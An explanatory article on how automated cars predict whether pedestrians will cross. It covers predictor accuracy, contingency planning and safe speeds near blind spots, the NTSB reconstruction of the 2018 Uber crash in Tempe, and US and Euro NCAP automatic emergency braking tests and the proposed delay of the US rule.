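Motion towards the road is a weak predictor of crossing four seconds before the event, when 38% of the crossers and 30% of the non-crossers were moving towards it. Standing still was more informative, since 34% of the crossers and 64% of the non-crossers did so.

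The planner needs the error rates of such predictions. At four seconds, crossers make up 27% of the windows. Combined with the published accuracy and F1, that share gives a recall of about 0.68 and a precision of about 0.64, so the car would get no warning for roughly a third of crossers, and roughly a third of its warnings would be false. At two seconds, recall is about 0.78 and precision about 0.71.

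Results in a new city would probably be worse, because a car on unfamiliar roads has no labelled examples for adjusting the threshold and the weight β. Vinkestijn and You chose both on one half of the test set and tested the model on the other half. Even with both adjusted on JAAD, the combined model had an F1 of 0.47 at four seconds. Always answering "crossing" would have scored 0.51, although 59 windows are too few to tell whether that difference is real. They did not connect the predictor to a planner, so it is unclear how many collisions the extra time would prevent.

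### Slowing down before the answer is clear

A car should not brake hard for every warning if a third of them are false, but ignoring them would waste the extra time they give. The planner can choose a response between these two. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and someone is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. One second from now, the car will be able to detect whether the person is crossing. It will then need the usual half-second before it can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

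| What the car does in the first second | If the person steps out | If the person stays |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | hits the person at 29 km/h | loses no time |
| Brakes gently (2 m/s²) | stops 1 metre short | loses about 0.2 s |
| Brakes hard (7 m/s²) | stops about 16 metres short | loses about 1.4 s and may surprise the driver behind |

Gentle braking prevents a serious collision if the person crosses, and delays the car by a fifth of a second if they stay on the pavement. A planner can find this option by making one plan for each case. Both plans must be identical for the first second, because it is not yet clear whether the person will cross. Engineers call this contingency planning.

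A planner also needs less evidence to slow slightly than to brake hard. The rule from the far-kerb case, which weighs a needless stop against an ignored crossing, only covers stopping or continuing. If the planner can also slow slightly, it can do so at a crossing probability of 5% and brake hard only when the evidence is strong or the last chance to stop is near.

This works only if pedestrians given a 5% chance of stepping out do so about 5% of the time, and crossing predictors were less well calibrated on unfamiliar roads. Small probabilities also add up on a busy street. If ten people stand at the kerb and each has an independent 5% chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, so a car that slows for each of them would be slow almost everywhere in a city centre.

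### How fast to pass a blind spot

The stopping-distance formula can also be solved for speed. If somebody could emerge at a distance d ahead, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Where a person may emerge | Highest speed that allows a full stop |
|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | 20 km/h |
| 10 m ahead | 32 km/h |
| 20 m ahead | 49 km/h |
| 30 m ahead | 62 km/h |

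Taken literally, this rule would bring the car to a standstill beside every parked van, because the distance to the van's front corner shrinks to zero as the car draws level. The way out is that a person who emerges very late reaches the car's path only after the car has passed. What matters then is the sideways gap s between the van and the car's path. If the person walks at speed w, the car can either pass first or stop in time as long as

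v ≤ 2a(s/w − t)

For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, the highest safe speed is 8 km/h with a gap of 1 metre and 42 km/h with a gap of 2 metres. Where the road is wide enough, moving over by a metre helps much more than slowing down by a few kilometres per hour. For a child who runs out at 3 metres per second, the highest safe speed is 8 km/h with a gap of 2 metres, and no speed is safe with a gap of 1 metre.

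These limits assume that a van always hides a pedestrian. A planner that estimates how likely this is, like the one Chen and colleagues simulated, can pass most vans faster, with a small risk of a collision.

### Should a car rely less on predicted intention?

According to the second formula, a car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts only when a pedestrian takes the first step can stop for, or pass ahead of, anyone who walks from a starting point more than about 2.2 metres from its path. The car needs to predict or slow down in advance only for people who start closer than that or who run.

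This supports the view that automated cars should depend less on guesses about what pedestrians intend to do. Predictors transfer poorly to new roads and partly copy the reactions of the human drivers in their training data. Ordinary emergency braking reacts to movement and distance, and its effect on crashes has been measured in real traffic. Vinkestijn and You cite a 2022 study by Cicchino, in which cars with emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The study found no reduction on roads with speed limits above 50 mph (80 km/h), where the distances in the first table become very long.

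The usual reply is that a car without predictions has to be cautious all the time. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the drawbacks of driving slowly and stopping whenever the situation is uncertain. Traffic flows less well, the cars waste fuel, and pedestrians may learn to take advantage of them. Two cautious parties can also get stuck waiting for each other to go.

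Cars that brake unexpectedly also risk being hit from behind. Uber's automated test cars had 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The count does not show how often the test car had braked for no good reason, and human drivers also get hit from behind at traffic lights.

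Intention can be estimated from less than the full set of images, poses and masks. Sun and colleagues calculate how much a pedestrian would have to accelerate to reach the meeting point at the same moment as the car:

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here d is the pedestrian's distance from the meeting point, v is the walking speed and T is the time until the car gets there. For someone 3 metres away who walks at 1.5 metres per second, the result is −0.3 metres per second squared if the car is three seconds away. That person would have to slow down to collide with the car, and will probably go first. If the car is one second away, the result is 3 metres per second squared, which means the person would have to sprint to reach the meeting point when the car does, and will probably wait.

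Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the two parts of this formula, using 275 encounters at junctions without traffic lights. It identified who would go first with 95% accuracy. However, the encounters came from drone footage, in which parked cars don't hide pedestrians, and the pedestrians were already interacting closely with a vehicle.

The team then used the estimate to decide when a car should display a signal to the pedestrian. In a virtual-reality experiment, people crossed more efficiently with this signal than with one that always came on at a fixed distance. It also distracted their gaze less, and safety was about the same.

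The two positions can be reconciled, because a car can use predicted intention to slow down early and still brake in an emergency whatever the prediction was. The danger arises when the car brakes late or not at all because of a prediction or to avoid a false alarm.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, far from any marked crossing. Street lights lit the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

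The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 71 km/h and was about 108 metres away, nearly three times the distance it needed to stop under the assumptions used above. This is what the software then made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
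| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

Two design decisions explain this pattern. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. The software also stopped using an object's past positions whenever its class changed. After each change, it therefore treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new object, usually a stationary one. Once she had stayed in one class long enough for the software to record new past positions,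 it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

Her movement was simple enough to predict without any of this. Judging by the lane widths, she walked a little over 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, at about 1.6 metres per second. A system that kept her past positions and extended them in a straight line would probably have predicted, several seconds before the impact, that she would be in front of the car.

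The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But investigators also explain in the report that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian and measured their speed. The changes in how it classified her may therefore have mattered as much as the failure to design for jaywalking.

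Darkness was a smaller problem than it might appear. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but radar and lidar had detected her more than three seconds before that. A car with only that camera would have had to brake almost immediately. According to the NTSB, visibility at the site was considerably better than it looks in one of the videos.

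The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The company feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

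Braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before the impact, would have helped only a little. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. Most of the chance to avoid the crash had been lost in the preceding four seconds, when the predicted path was wrong.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but it was off. Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one set of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly without needing to predict what she intended to do. In some of these, the car only had to slow down, which gave her time to walk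 clear of its path. In the other three versions, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h.

These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians.

The NTSB faulted the operator and Uber as well as the software. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. They also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

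That finding concerns a path predictor that combined lidar, radar and cameras, not crossing predictors like those tested on PIE and JAAD. Those predictors have a similar problem, though, because they also lose their history when a track breaks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and to brake to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

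### What the braking tests require

No current US or European test checks whether a car can predict that a pedestrian at the kerb will cross. The tests cover automatic emergency braking, which reacts to an imminent collision. Testers move a dummy into the car's path and record whether the car hits it.

The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers new vehicles up to 4,536 kilograms. It requires pedestrian braking at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h, a range that just includes the speed of the car in Tempe. In the tests, the car must not touch the dummy.

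For tests in darkness, light on the track other than the car's own headlights may not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers use both low and high beams, so a car cannot pass by relying on high beams that drivers often leave off. But they test only on dry roads, without rain or fog and with clean sensors.

The US tests also include a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction. The government corrected an error in that scenario in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024). Adults and children can cross from the left or right, according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment.

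Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, tests similar situations. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes an adult who walks out from the near side, an adult who runs from the far side, and a child who runs out from behind an obstruction on the near side. The far-side adult has not crossed yet, so this scenario does not test the far-kerb case. Euro NCAP runs all three tests by day and by night, according to MathWorks' documentation for its simulation software.

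A manufacturer could tune its system to these exact situations, so Euro NCAP adds variations called robustness layers. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) explains how laboratories should check the performance a manufacturer claims. In one variation, the near-side pedestrian moves at 8 km/h, faster than a normal walk. Others add roadside clutter, hide part of the scene or shine a glaring light at the car.

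| | US Standard No. 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | at most 0.2 lux, with low and high beams | yes, in all three crossing scenarios above |
| Behind an obstruction | yes | running child |
| From the far side | adult or child | running adult |
| Legal requirement | yes, from September 2029 | no, a consumer rating |
| Status in December 2026 | proposal to delay until September 2031 | in use since January 2026 |

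Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but their scoring gives manufacturers a reason to take them seriously. Frontal collisions, including those with pedestrians, account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

### The proposed delay in the United States

On 24 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Smaller ones would have until September 2032. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment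 once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

NHTSA's reason is that the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, the same concern that led Uber to suppress braking.

The same test results could support the opposite conclusion, because a deadline pushes manufacturers to improve. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It also found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated cars, which depend on automatic braking.

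David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), had already thought 2029 too late. He welcomed the rule because the institute's research had found that automatic braking for pedestrians performed poorly in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024).

Most new US cars already have some form of automatic braking. In December 2026 the IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, the same weight limit as in the federal rule. The rule would also require the equipment to meet a performance standard for pedestrians at night, which the promise did not.

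Buyers cannot use the government's ratings to compare how well older models brake for pedestrians. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to the ratings from model year 2026, but postponed this by one year (Federal Register, 2025).

Buyers can learn little from either programme about needless braking for pedestrians. The US standard limits false braking, but the equipment for that test includes a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, so the results show little about how a car responds to people waiting at the kerb. In Euro NCAP's crossing scenarios, the car would always hit the dummy if it did not brake, so recognising someone who will stay on the pavement does not improve its score. A test with a dummy that walks up to the kerb and stops, by day and by night, would show whether a car can recognise this.
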